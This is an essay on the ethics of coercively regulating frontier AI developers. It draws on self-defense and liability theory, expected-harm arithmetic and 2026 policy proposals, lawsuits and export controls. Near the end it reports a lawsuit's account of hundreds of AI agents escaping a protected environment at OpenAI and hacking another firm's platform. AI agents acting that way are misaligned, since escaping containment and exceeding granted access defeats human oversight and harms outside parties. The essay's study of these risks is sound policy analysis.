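Under Lazar's own rule, a defensive harm is necessary if, compared with each less harmful option, the extra protection it gives the victims justifies the extra harm it does. Lazar writes each option as a pair of numbers, for the harm it inflicts and the harm it averts. If one option is [10, 10] and another is [15, 14], the second inflicts five more units of harm to avert only four more, so it is unnecessary. The units are *morally weighted*, so harm to an attacker counts for less than the same harm to a bystander.

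McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, reaches a similar view. In one example, ten murderers are about to kill 100 people. A rescuer can kill all ten, with a 99% chance of saving the 100. Or he can kill just one murderer and be certain of saving them, but this will also kill two bystanders. McMahan thinks the rescuer should kill the ten, although this kills more people and is slightly less likely to work. He suggests starting from the least harmful option and asking whether the extra protection from a more harmful one would justify the extra harm.

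Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and Imminence*, agrees that a defender needn't always use the mildest means, but he would give her more freedom. On his account, which follows German law, she need only use the mildest of the methods that can be expected to provide a safe, immediate and conclusive defense. She may take a bigger risk to spare her attacker, but she doesn't have to. Steinhoff imagines a defender who is almost certain to survive if she shoots and has a 99% chance if she uses a taser. If the law required the taser, one innocent person would die in every 100 such attacks. Steinhoff asks why a defender who may kill 100 culpable attackers to save her own life may not kill one to remove a 1% risk.

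The comparison is good because both permissions allow a hundred attackers to die for each innocent person saved. But Steinhoff discusses culpable attackers and leaves innocent ones for another paper. In McMahan's closest case, a man is about to paralyze a woman through very slight negligence. She can either kill him and be certain of escaping, or use a harmless method that works 99.9% of the time. McMahan thinks she may not kill him to eliminate the remaining 0.1% risk of paralysis.

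These disagreements matter less for AI, because so many people share the risk. A tenth of a percentage point is a small difference in risk for one woman, but across eight billion people it means eight million expected deaths. Lazar accepts that a better chance of success counts for more when more lives depend on it. On his view and McMahan's, then, the public could use a harsher measure even if it was only slightly more likely to work than a milder one, much as Steinhoff would allow.

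Lazar and Steinhoff also agree that necessity depends on what a reasonable person would believe at the time. In Lazar's example, a man shoots his attacker because he cannot know that a hidden button under his desk would raise a barrier between them. In Steinhoff's, a cowboy shoots a hired killer, not knowing that the killer would have run away if anyone had said "Boo". An order to shut down A's systems could still have been necessary even if engineers discovered years later that a simple repair would have made them safe. But the standard includes all the evidence available to the defender, so a regulator who never asked A's engineers about a repair would have a much weaker case.

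### Does a small chance of killing billions count as much?

Larry Alexander (2011), in the encyclopedia entry *Self-Defense*, points out that people defend themselves before the harm happens, so they always act on a prediction. He complains that hardly anyone writing on the subject says how probable the attack and its consequences must be to justify force. The question seldom matters when the attacker is a man with a raised knife, but it can't be avoided in the case of AI.

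A natural place to start is the expected harm that a defensive measure averts:

*expected harm averted = (chance of the harm without the defense − chance with it) × size of the harm*

The table applies this to the two firms, counting only deaths among the eight billion people now alive.

| Measure | Chance without it | Chance with it | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop A alone, first case | 10% | 8% | 160 million |
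| Stop A alone, variant | 10% | 12% | None (it adds 160 million) |
| Stop both firms | 10% | 2% | 640 million |

The chance "with it" should allow for the possibility that the measure fails. If an order against A has only a 90% chance of working, it averts 1.8 points in the first case, or 144 million expected deaths. Doubts about the danger also lower the total, so someone who thinks it equally likely that these figures are right and that there is no danger should halve every number in the last column.

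Very different risks can produce the same number of expected deaths. In the first case, there is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong even if A carries on, and an 8% chance that everybody dies even if A stops. Stopping A therefore has a 98% chance of saving nobody and a 2% chance of saving everybody. By contrast, a company whose product gives each of eight billion people a separate 2% chance of dying would almost certainly kill about 160 million of them.

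People seem to have no less reason to complain about A's gamble just because it will probably kill nobody. Each person's chance of dying because of A is 2% in both cases, the same as if someone aimed a fifty-chamber revolver with one bullet at her and pulled the trigger. It doesn't help her that, if she dies, everyone else will too. Many people would think this made the gamble worse, since nobody would be left to carry on.

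Measured by expected deaths, A is 160 million times as dangerous as a murderer who will certainly kill one person. Proportionality already permits the murderer's victim to kill him if she has no other way to survive, and the public can't do 160 million times as much to A's directors. A's larger number of expected deaths makes narrow proportionality very easy to satisfy, but the public is still limited by necessity and by the harm it would do to people who aren't liable.

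The amount of force allowed can't depend on expected harm alone, however. Suppose a student's homework project has a one-in-eight-billion chance of killing everyone. That too comes to one expected death, but nobody would say the student may be treated like a murderer. One reason is that nobody can measure such a tiny chance, so the figure is only a guess. Another is that almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster, so if such tiny chances were enough to make people liable, everyone would be liable all the time.

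### Careful people and distant harms

Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, asks which risks can make a person liable. She compares McMahan's conscientious driver with a homeowner who switches on his hall light at nine every evening, until one evening, by an extraordinary coincidence, the switch will send a deadly flash of lightning through his neighbor's house. Neither surprise nor conceivability distinguishes the two cases, since both harms would be surprising and both are conceivable. Burri proposes asking whether the activity comes with duties of care. Drivers must, for example, learn how to drive and slow down in bad weather, whereas nobody has to take precautions before switching on a light.

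By this test, building frontier AI is clearly a risky activity, unlike the student's homework, which carries no safety duties. The companies have written long safety policies for it, and some of their senior staff think a catastrophe is quite likely.

Burri then argues that even the driver may not be liable. Burri thinks the driver's choice to take a risk can justify making her bear the harm only if she knew what might happen to her as a result, she had decent alternatives in a reasonably just society, and there was some further moral reason for making people like her bear it. Since we think people may defend themselves in unjust societies too, Burri suggests that liability more plausibly depends on culpability.

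Her argument concerns people who take *permissible* risks, and in the first case A's risk isn't permissible. But if duress completely excuses A's directors, they are not culpable, and so would not be liable on either her suggestion or Ferzan's theory. Her conditions are still useful for someone who sides with McMahan. A's directors have excellent alternatives, since they could find other work or live on their savings, and if a law announced the penalties in advance, they would know what might happen to them if they raced. A junior engineer with a family to support has a better claim that the choice was unfair.

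Steinhoff instead thinks the generous rule for defenders applies only when an attack is under way or about to begin, though the harm itself can come later. If someone is about to shoot you with a painless ray that will kill you in ten years, you may defend yourself now. But an attacker must show that he intends to attack at once, and A's directors don't intend to attack anyone.

Steinhoff has a separate category for force against dangerous people who aren't attackers, which he calls *justifying defensive emergency*, after German law. It sets stricter limits on the defender, and if she uses lethal or extremely harmful force, the other person may fight back. On this view, the public would be allowed less force against A than against a gunman, and A's directors could resist an attempt to kill them. They would have a much weaker case for resisting a court order, which is neither lethal nor extremely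 harmful.

### Developers who would be replaced

In the first case, A's departure lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. Suppose instead that a third company, C, is ready to hire A's engineers and take over its computers. If A stops, C takes its place and the chance of catastrophe stays at 10%. A's directors can then say that stopping them would achieve nothing.

McMahan has an example that supports them. A murderer is about to kill a woman who has a gun with one bullet. If she shoots him, a second murderer will kill her a moment later. McMahan thinks it would be disproportionate to kill the first man to give her one more moment of life, and that it would wrong him. He compares this murderer with a man who tries to kill a woman by pinching her, in the false belief that she is a hemophiliac. She can prevent the pinch only by killing him. Although he is trying to murder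 her, he will cause her only a moment's pain, and McMahan thinks it clear that she may not kill him. If a moment's pain is worse than losing a moment of life, the woman facing the pinch has more to gain by killing than the woman facing two murderers.

Helen Frowe, whom McMahan quotes, disagrees because the woman can still prevent this man from killing her, even though she can't prevent her death. Frowe adds that you may kill someone who is trying to murder you even if you are certain to die of an illness the next day. Frances Kamm similarly holds that we should consider wrongdoers one at a time, comparing what we do to each with the wrong he would do. McMahan replies that an act can be a grave wrong even if preventing it does the victim very little good, and that only that good counts toward proportionality.

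Frowe's illness example is persuasive, but a day is worth much more than a moment. Stopping an AI developer also gains more than a moment, because a replacement needs time to catch up. If C needs a year, stopping A postpones two percentage points of risk by a year. That delay saves an expected 160 million years of life, which is more than enough to justify a legal order even on McMahan's view.

McMahan's argument also depends on the woman having only one bullet. With two, she could shoot both murderers and live, and neither could object that the other would have killed her anyway. Similarly, if developers A, B and C would each take over from the others, each can object that stopping it alone is pointless, but that objection fails against a measure that stops all three. The objection is strongest for individuals, since a board can appoint a new chief executive in days.

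### Employees, investors and chip suppliers

A's directors couldn't train anything without engineers, money and chips. The nearest debate in the literature is about civilians who contribute to an unjust war. In *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, Fabre (2009) notes that civilians often take part in wars, although the laws of war protect them from attack. Fabre, McMahan and Lazar have all suggested that civilians' contributions are usually too small or remote to make them liable to attack, according to *Causal Contribution in War*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere.

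Tadros is less protective of civilians. He argues that they can have a duty to bear some of the burden of stopping their state's unjust war if they have contributed to its economy or benefited from the state, even if they aren't responsible for the war. McMahan (2012), in *Individual Liability in War*, answers that nearly everyone with a job makes a tiny contribution of this kind, and that because economies are so closely connected, much of the world's population would share this duty whenever any large country fought an unjust war.

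Applied to AI, however, "tiny" is ambiguous. Suppose A has 4,000 employees and we divide its 160 million expected deaths equally among them. Each employee's share is 40,000, which is not tiny. But if we divide the same total among 100 million paying customers, each customer is responsible for 1.6 expected deaths, more than the murderer of one person. This is absurd, since A would carry on anyway if any one customer canceled.

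Asking what difference a person makes has the opposite problem, though it seems a better test. If A could quickly replace any of its engineers, none of them makes much difference, although together they build the whole system. *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, another post on the same blog, raises this problem about war, arguing that many soldiers would escape liability if liability required a causal contribution. More fundamentally, Carolina Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* questions an assumption the usual defense of civilians relies on, that one person can be more of a cause than another.

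In most practical cases, the public can avoid this problem by acting against the firm rather than individual engineers. An order to stop a training run works whether or not any single engineer's work makes a difference, which leaves the question of whether each person's loss is fair. An engineer who knowingly works on the dangerous system has little ground to complain about losing that job. But a cleaner who loses her job is not liable, and her work makes no difference to the danger, so her loss needs a lesser-evil justification and she has a good claim to compensation.

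McMahan's remarks on people who *profit* from a war suggest how to treat investors. He thinks that people with wrongful gains may have to give them up if this would help the victims, and may have to bear losses from economic sanctions. But profit alone can't justify taking more than the gains. Suppose a retired teacher's pension fund put $1,000 of her money into A without her knowledge, and her stake is now worth $5,000. On this principle she may have to lose the $4,000 gain. Taking her original $1,000 needs another justification, such as that it is the lesser evil. A venture capitalist who read the risk estimates and paid for the training run is different, because he is also responsible for part of the danger.

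A chip supplier is further from the danger than an engineer, but stopping its sales may avert much more of the risk. If A and B both depend on one supplier, a halt to its sales could stop both firms and avert all eight points. If the supplier's directors know what the chips are for, they resemble the designer in one of McMahan's examples rather than his farmer whose taxes help to pay for a war. The designer's enormous remote-controlled plane, built with untested technology, is going to crash, and McMahan thinks that a bystander in its path may divert it onto the designer. The directors are less responsible than the designer, because the buyers decide what to do with the chips. Still, losing two customers is a small harm beside 640 million expected deaths. Necessity would limit the ban to sales for dangerous training, so hospitals and universities could still buy chips.

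McMahan also thinks that if civilians have any duty about an unjust war, it is most plausibly a duty to oppose it, and that those who take reasonable steps to do so are not liable. An engineer who objects to the race and presses for a joint stop would have some claim to this protection, but a weaker one if she keeps training the system, because she would still be adding to the danger she opposes.

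### One rule for both firms

Suppose a government can either seize A's data centers and ban its directors from the industry, or order both firms to stop. Say the seizure does 10 units of harm and the joint order does 3 to each firm. In Lazar's notation, with expected deaths averted in millions, the seizure is [10, 160] and the joint order is [6, 640]. The joint order does less harm and averts four times as many expected deaths, so the seizure is unnecessary on the views of Lazar, McMahan and Steinhoff.

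The joint order is easier on A partly because it removes the pressure that A complains of. Ford describes a case in which mobsters threaten to kill Smith's children unless he kills Jones. Alexander, whom Ford cites, considers a version in which the mobsters hold a gun on Smith, and argues that if Jones could stop Smith by killing the mobsters, he should kill them rather than Smith. The AI race has no equivalent of the mobsters, so the way to remove the pressure is an order that binds both firms. Such an order relieves each firm of the pressure from its rival, and nobody has to be harmed as the source of the threat.

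The joint order might fail, for instance if one firm could move abroad. If it has a chance *r* of taking effect, and both firms carry on otherwise, it averts 8*r* points. That is more than the 2 points from stopping A in the first case whenever *r* is above one in four. The government could also try the joint order first and stop A alone only if that fails. This averts 8*r* + 2(1 − *r*) = 2 + 6*r* points, which is more than stopping A alone from the start would avert whenever *r* is above zero.

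This assumes that trying the joint order first takes no time. Suppose that A's two points of danger build up evenly over ten years. Each year of negotiation then adds a fifth of a point, or 16 million expected deaths. Temporarily suspending A might therefore be necessary while the government works on a joint rule, provided that the suspension didn't make B more reckless. A suspension that the government can lift does less harm than breaking A up for good, including if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

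If A ignored a joint order, the government could go further. McMahan argues that when a person refuses to bear a harm he has an enforceable duty to bear, others may impose it on him. McMahan also thinks they may do him additional harm if they need to. The government could therefore fine A for disobeying and then seize its computers, even if seizing them at the start would have been excessive.

Stopping both firms would also affect far more people who aren't liable. Suppose their systems would have led to medicines saving five million lives a year, and the order lasts ten years. The order would then lead to 50 million deaths and avert 640 million expected deaths, or about thirteen for each life lost. If stopping A alone led to half as many deaths, it would avert only about six for each life lost. Most of the people who wait longer for a medicine also gain from the lower risk of catastrophe,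 and McMahan thinks a measure wrongs people less if they could expect to benefit from it. But a patient with six months to live gains almost nothing from the lower risk, so the government would have a strong reason to exempt medical systems that add little to the danger.

If the government could have bound both firms but seized A's data centers anyway, the seizure would be unnecessary. McMahan imagines a woman who could safely walk away from a would-be murderer and call the police, but decides to kill him. He thinks she wrongs the man. Because the man is more responsible than she is, he may knock the gun out of her hand, even if this injures her, but he may not kill her. If she needlessly harms him, she owes him partial compensation. Frowe and Quong disagree, holding that an attacker can be liable to unnecessary harm. On McMahan's view, A's directors could challenge the seizure in court and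 recover part of their losses, but could not demand to resume racing.

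## Coercive regulation as defense of others

When a government orders a firm to stop training a model, it mostly protects people other than the officials who sign the order. This is *third-party defense*, the use of force by someone other than the victim to protect the victim. A passer-by who pulls a mugger off an old man is doing the same thing. The Model Penal Code lets people defend others on much the same terms as they may defend themselves, but some philosophical accounts of self-defense do not easily explain why.

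### May an outsider do what the victim may?

Accounts based on liability easily explain why a third party may defend a victim. If an attacker has lost his right not to be stopped, a stranger who stops him doesn't wrong him any more than the victim would. The permission is harder to explain on accounts based on the victim's special concern for her own life, such as Quong's. Suppose an innocent man is falling toward a sunbather, who can save herself only by shifting her awning, which will deflect him to his death. On these accounts, she may shift it because the life at stake is hers. A stranger on the next deck sees two innocent people, one of whom will die, and has no reason to prefer the sunbather.

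The victim's husband might share her special concern for her life, but a passing stranger doesn't. Perhaps she could ask the stranger to act for her, as she might hire a bodyguard. Peter Vallentyne, in *Foreword for the Participants in the Penn Workshop on Targeted Killing*, holds that victims have a moral power to let other people help enforce their rights. But he thinks the victim has a right against the person who threatens her, which others can help enforce. If she only has permission to favor her own life, asking the stranger for help doesn't give him that permission, because the life at stake isn't his.

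Governments can mostly avoid this problem with racers because they can rely on the liability of A's directors, who are responsible for the danger. An official who ignored liability and only counted lives would still side with eight billion people over the directors.

Another difficulty is that some of the victims may not want to be defended. We don't normally let a stranger drag a willing boxer out of the ring for his own good, and some people would accept A's two percentage points of added risk in return for an earlier cure for their disease. Vallentyne agrees that people can give up their rights of enforcement. But each person can give up only her own, and A can't endanger the willing without endangering everyone else. As long as some people refuse, the government still has their rights to enforce.

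### Vallentyne on people who are not to blame

Vallentyne asks what we may do to someone who is about to infringe our rights but isn't responsible for acting wrongly. In one example, a man is about to switch on a light. He has no way of knowing that the switch will set off a bomb that will reduce a woman's well-being by ten units. She may harm him to prevent this if three conditions hold. Harming him must reduce the harm she would otherwise suffer. She must have no other option that protects her just as well, infringes nobody else's rights and is better for him. The harm must also be proportionate. If he bears no responsibility, it may be no greater than the harm he would suffer under the option that minimizes their combined loss.

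Suppose a defender has three options. She can do nothing and suffer ten units of harm, inflict ten units on the man threatening her and suffer none, or inflict two units on him and suffer one. The totals are 10, 10 and 3, so she may inflict only two units, the option with the lowest total. If the man were responsible for the harm he threatens, Vallentyne would raise the permitted total by those ten units, and she could then inflict ten. Vallentyne admits that he has no compelling argument for raising it by exactly that amount.

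Vallentyne thinks that irresistible duress, such as a credible threat to torture and kill someone's family, can remove responsibility for harm altogether. On his account, though, others may still inflict some defensive harm on a person under that much pressure, and AI developers racing each other are under far less.

In A's case, suppose we count a death as 100 units of harm, so that two percentage points of risk give each person an expected harm of 2 units. Suppose also that a stop order would harm the director who controls A by 5 units. If we count only one citizen's risk, the order is disproportionate even if the director is fully responsible, because full responsibility raises the total permitted harm only to 4 units. But three citizens together face an expected harm of 6 units, so an order that protects them is proportionate even if the director bears no responsibility. Adding up people's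 risks goes beyond the principle that Vallentyne defends, which counts only harm to the defender. However, he calls a version that also counts harm to others plausible, and he hopes to extend his account to third-party defense.

By the same calculation, the combined risk to fifty-one people would outweigh the director's death. But sending a gunman would fail the necessity requirement, because the government could stop the director with a letter.

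Vallentyne also sees no difference in principle between someone who is 90% likely to do harm in two minutes and someone who is 90% likely to do it in two years, although the longer wait usually leaves more ways to prevent the harm. Many people find this principle alarming when it is used to justify attacking others, but we already accept it in regulation, where a building inspector may close a balcony years before it would have fallen.

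### Duties that need no fault

A driver who develops epilepsy has done nothing wrong. The licensing authority may still take away her license, and the police may stop her if she drives anyway. She has a duty not to drive while she might have a seizure at the wheel, and others may enforce it without showing that she is at fault. They need to show only that her driving would endanger people and that she can fairly be asked to give it up.

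A's directors have a similar duty not to endanger others, and unlike a man falling off a cliff, they can comply with it. Justifying a stop order therefore depends much less on the theory of liability than justifying violence does, and hardly at all on how good the directors' excuse is.

The excuse of duress matters more to fines than to preventive measures. A fine for racing to build AI last year, before any rule existed, is a punishment, and it is unfair to punish people who had a complete excuse. Stop orders, license conditions, and charges that rise with the danger a firm creates are about the future and don't imply blame. If duress excuses racers, the government should use these measures and save fines for firms that break a rule announced in advance.

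Armed police ultimately enforce an order, but they come only if A refuses to obey, refuses to pay the fine and then tries to keep its computers from the bailiffs. A makes a new choice at each step and has less of an excuse each time, provided that the order binds its rivals too. This is a reason to reject the objection that an order is just indirect violence.

### What a joint rule does to the excuse

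Suppose each firm's yearly profit, in billions of dollars, depends on what both firms do. A firm that stops can keep selling its existing models and no longer pays for new ones, but loses its customers if its rival keeps improving.

| | B races | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 9, B earns 0 |
| **A stops** | A earns 0, B earns 9 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Without a rule, A and B each earn more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn $5 billion each when they could have earned $6 billion. If a law stops both, A can no longer say that stopping would ruin it. A could still earn $9 billion by cheating, but the extra $3 billion is an ordinary motive for breaking the law and doesn't amount to duress, because A no longer needs to race to survive.

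If the law binds only A, A still faces ruin by obeying it, so A has the same excuse for breaking the law that it had for racing.

The law must also deter A, which gains at most $5 billion by racing, so the expected fine must be larger than that. If regulators catch one violation in four, the fine has to exceed $20 billion. If they catch nine in ten, about $5.6 billion is enough. Because defenders should do no more harm than necessary, the government has a reason to pay for better inspection before it raises the fines. Inspection also reassures A that B isn't cheating. If A suspected that B was, the pressure to race would return. In his September essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

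Companies would find it hard to create such a rule by themselves. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei, who wrote in November that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. An agreement could also be illegal. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of unlawfully restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. Whether or not the users win, a firm can cite the suit as a reason not to make a deal with its rivals, but not as a reason to disobey a statute.

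### Compensating a firm bound alone

If an inspector finds rats in two restaurants but closes only one because he likes to eat at the other, the owner of the closed restaurant can complain of unfair treatment and demand that the inspector close the other one too. But the owner can't demand to reopen, and has no claim to the money he would have made by serving contaminated food.

A firm that is stopped alone is in much the same position. In the table, A's profit falls from 5 to 0 if the government stops only A. A has no right to the 5, because it earned that money by endangering people. It has a better complaint that it would have earned 6 if the government had stopped B as well. B's profit rises from 5 to 9 because its rival has gone. If the government could have stopped B and chose not to, it seems fairer to compensate A with a levy on B's extra $4 billion than with taxpayers' money, since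 taxpayers were among the people in danger.

A would have a stronger claim against the taxpayer if the government had encouraged it to race. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that President Trump favors rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China and has so far encouraged companies to police themselves. A firm that built data centers in reliance on that policy could reasonably ask for some of the cost back, but not for permission to keep using them for dangerous training, since the government can't give away other people's right not to be endangered.

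Vallentyne thinks that a person who unjustly infringes someone's rights owes whoever enforces those rights the reasonable cost of doing so. On that view, developers racing to build AI should pay for their own inspectors, as banks and drug companies often do.

### The proposals of 2026

No national proposal made in the United States in 2026 had become binding law by early December. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

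The employees' letter of July 28, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks for the least. It asks the government to support developing the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would need, but not yet to slow development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI's statement about the letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

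Amodei's essay of September 12 went further, proposing embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. On September 29 the labs signed an accord at the White House, but it was voluntary.

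On November 30 Amodei outlined legislation that would bind every frontier company. They would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, disclose serious incidents, submit their models to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A fourth principle would prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The fifth principle would moderate the speed of progress across the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two other terms, that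 states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and for labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further than either. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI. If so, the list of traits needs narrowing, because banning systems that add little danger would do harm for little extra protection.

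The last proposal would have a court act instead of Congress. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking to freeze frontier development (summarized in Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, on the legal site Just Security). EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the court to bar more capable systems and to bar AI from independently conducting or directing research into them. By November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

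Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The nonprofits argue that the five developers are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property. They also reject something close to the racers' plea, writing in a passage quoted by Swenson that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". A court order against all five would bind the main American rivals at once, relieving much of the pressure that makes the race seem inevitable to each of them. It wouldn't bind developers abroad or any American company the plaintiffs left out.

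### Has a racer who asks for rules consented to them?

If A's directors have asked for a law, perhaps the government needn't worry about their rights. A person who consents to a harm isn't wronged by it and has no obvious claim to compensation.

Suppose all the bakers in a town would like Sundays off, but each opens because the others do. They ask the council to close every bakery on Sundays. They have consented to that rule, and a baker caught selling rolls on a Sunday can't complain that the council forced its will on him. But they haven't consented to an order that closes only one bakery, or that closes them all on Saturdays as well.

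Amodei's request has similar limits. He asked for rules that bind every frontier company but rejected a pause in the same essay, so he can't have consented to the Sanders bill or to the freeze that the nonprofits want. The employees who signed the July letter asked only for tools, and an engineer can't consent on behalf of her company. A chief executive doesn't clearly commit the company's shareholders by publishing an essay, either.

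If Congress passed a 60-day waiting period for everyone, Anthropic could hardly argue that the burden was intolerable, since its own chief executive proposed it. His request is also evidence of what the directors would choose without the pressure, so a joint rule would partly help them do what they already want.

A racer who asks for rules can also act before they arrive. Stanton reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period and postponed training its next model from November to January. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the 14-day wait, if kept up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that postponing the training would delay it by two or three days. These small effects support the plea that one firm can't do much alone, but they also make it harder for a rival to justify having done less.

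### Capture, mistakes and foreign rivals

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the many small companies that make custom models can't. In September, Karpf (2026) also objected, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, to letting Anthropic's chief executive decide how fast everyone goes, because the company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

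Both critics give Congress a good reason not to let the companies write the law, but not a reason to do nothing. Karpf himself thinks an unregulated race among a few companies is a recipe for the worst outcomes. Sacks's point about costs also fits the ordinary limits on defensive force. A small company that adds almost nothing to the danger isn't liable to a heavy burden, so the government should exempt it if the public would be just as safe. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about some small models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify, so the exemption should depend on how dangerous a model is rather than on the size of the company.

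A more serious objection is that the government may have the risk wrong, in which case a stop order would lead to needless deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose again that AI would lead to medicines saving five million lives a year. A ten-year stop would then result in 50 million deaths, so it would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than five-eighths of a percentage point before it could be expected to save more lives than it lost. Since the patients aren't liable to be harmed, the government would need to be confident of a reduction several times larger.

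A waiting period is much easier to defend. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Even if every new medicine came five months late, causing about two million deaths on the same assumption, a fall in risk of about a fortieth of a percentage point would offset them. So people who are very unsure about the danger can still support a short delay, and they may learn enough during it to decide about a longer one. Lifland thinks disputes over whether to block particular models are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power to block them, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

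The last objection is that a domestic rule restrains A and B but leaves their foreign rivals free. Suppose that if the government stops both firms, there is a probability *s* that a more careless foreign developer takes the lead, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 12%. Otherwise the chance falls to 2%. The overall chance, in percent, is then 2(1 − *s*) + 12*s*, or 2 + 10*s*, which is below the original 10% if *s* is less than 0.8. The figures are invented, but they show that an opponent of the rule has to argue that a foreign rival probably would take over, not just that one might.

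Amodei would reduce that probability by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centers and protecting American models from theft. Lifland doubts this is enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause now and try to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. On either view, the foreign rival limits how long a country should slow down on its own, but a country with any lead can start slowing down without falling behind.

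## Sanctions and force between states

Suppose firm B is in another country, whose government wants B to keep racing. A's government can't order B to stop, but it can bar its own companies from selling chips to B, freeze B's money, penalize foreigners who deal with B or, at the extreme, bomb B's data centers.

### Who bears the cost of a sanction

In *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion*, Millar and Tilahun (2026) question the common view that sanctions are a humane middle course between diplomacy and war, because sanctions have done so much harm.

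In *The Morality of Sanctions* (2015), the political theorist James Pattison defends sanctions against the objections that they hurt people indiscriminately and use the suffering of the innocent to put pressure on their rulers. He replies that innocent people also suffer if other countries go to war or do nothing, and that sanctions are more likely to distribute the harm fairly. This argument applies well to the AI race. If nobody acts, a farmer in Bolivia bears the same added risk of death as B's directors, though he has no part in the race. A chip ban moves some of the burden onto B and the chipmakers who lose its business. It also works by depriving B of chips it needs, so it doesn't depend on making the population miserable enough to protest.

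In *Economic Statecraft* (2018), Cécile Fabre starts from the idea that people have a right to trade across borders, so a government needs a reason to stop them. Hecht's (2020) review of the book identifies three. People whose trade contributes to human rights violations have no right to that trade. Others may have to bear some burden because they owe the victims help or repair. People with no such duty may still have to suffer if that is the lesser evil. If racing violates the public's rights, the first reason covers B and a broker who knowingly supplies it with chips. The second might cover a bank that profits from B's business without helping to build anything. The third covers a patient in B's country whose hospital can't get chips for its scanners, though wide proportionality strictly limits the harm it can justify.

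Fabre counts the harm to everyone a sanction affects, and she thinks governments often lack the evidence to judge whether a sanction is proportionate. Since she considers doing wrongful harm worse than allowing it, she would usually err on the side of not imposing sanctions, and she prefers "very limited, highly targeted" ones. Christian Barry, in a critical notice of *Economic Statecraft*, doubts that a government which lets its companies keep trading is merely allowing harm. It may be contributing to the harm, because it enforces the contracts and recognizes the other side's title to the goods it sells. His point is even stronger for chips, since a country that sells B the chips for a dangerous training run is contributing to the danger and would mainly be ceasing to help if it refused.

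Suppose that stopping B alone would avert 160 million expected deaths, and that a chip ban would lead to the deaths of 100,000 patients in B's country. Even if the ban had only a 1% chance of stopping B, it would avert 1.6 million expected deaths, or sixteen for each patient who died. But if the danger were a tenth as large as the government believed, the ban would avert only 1.6 expected deaths for each patient, which is far too few to justify letting those patients die.

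Governments can also shift the burden of a sanction. *Political effectiveness, negative externalities, and the ethics of economic sanctions* argues that even targeted sanctions often fail, and that they harm opposition groups and marginalized people while the elite stays insulated. If smugglers get 10,000 chips past a ban, a government determined to race will probably supply B before any hospital. A ban on all chips could therefore hurt harmless users first and B last. Licensing hospitals to buy chips, and inspecting where the chips go, would do less harm.

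### American export controls in 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets the main American controls on AI chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The bureau now considers applications case by case. The seller must certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for their own chips, that the buyer screens its customers, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what American users receive. The most advanced chips remain banned.

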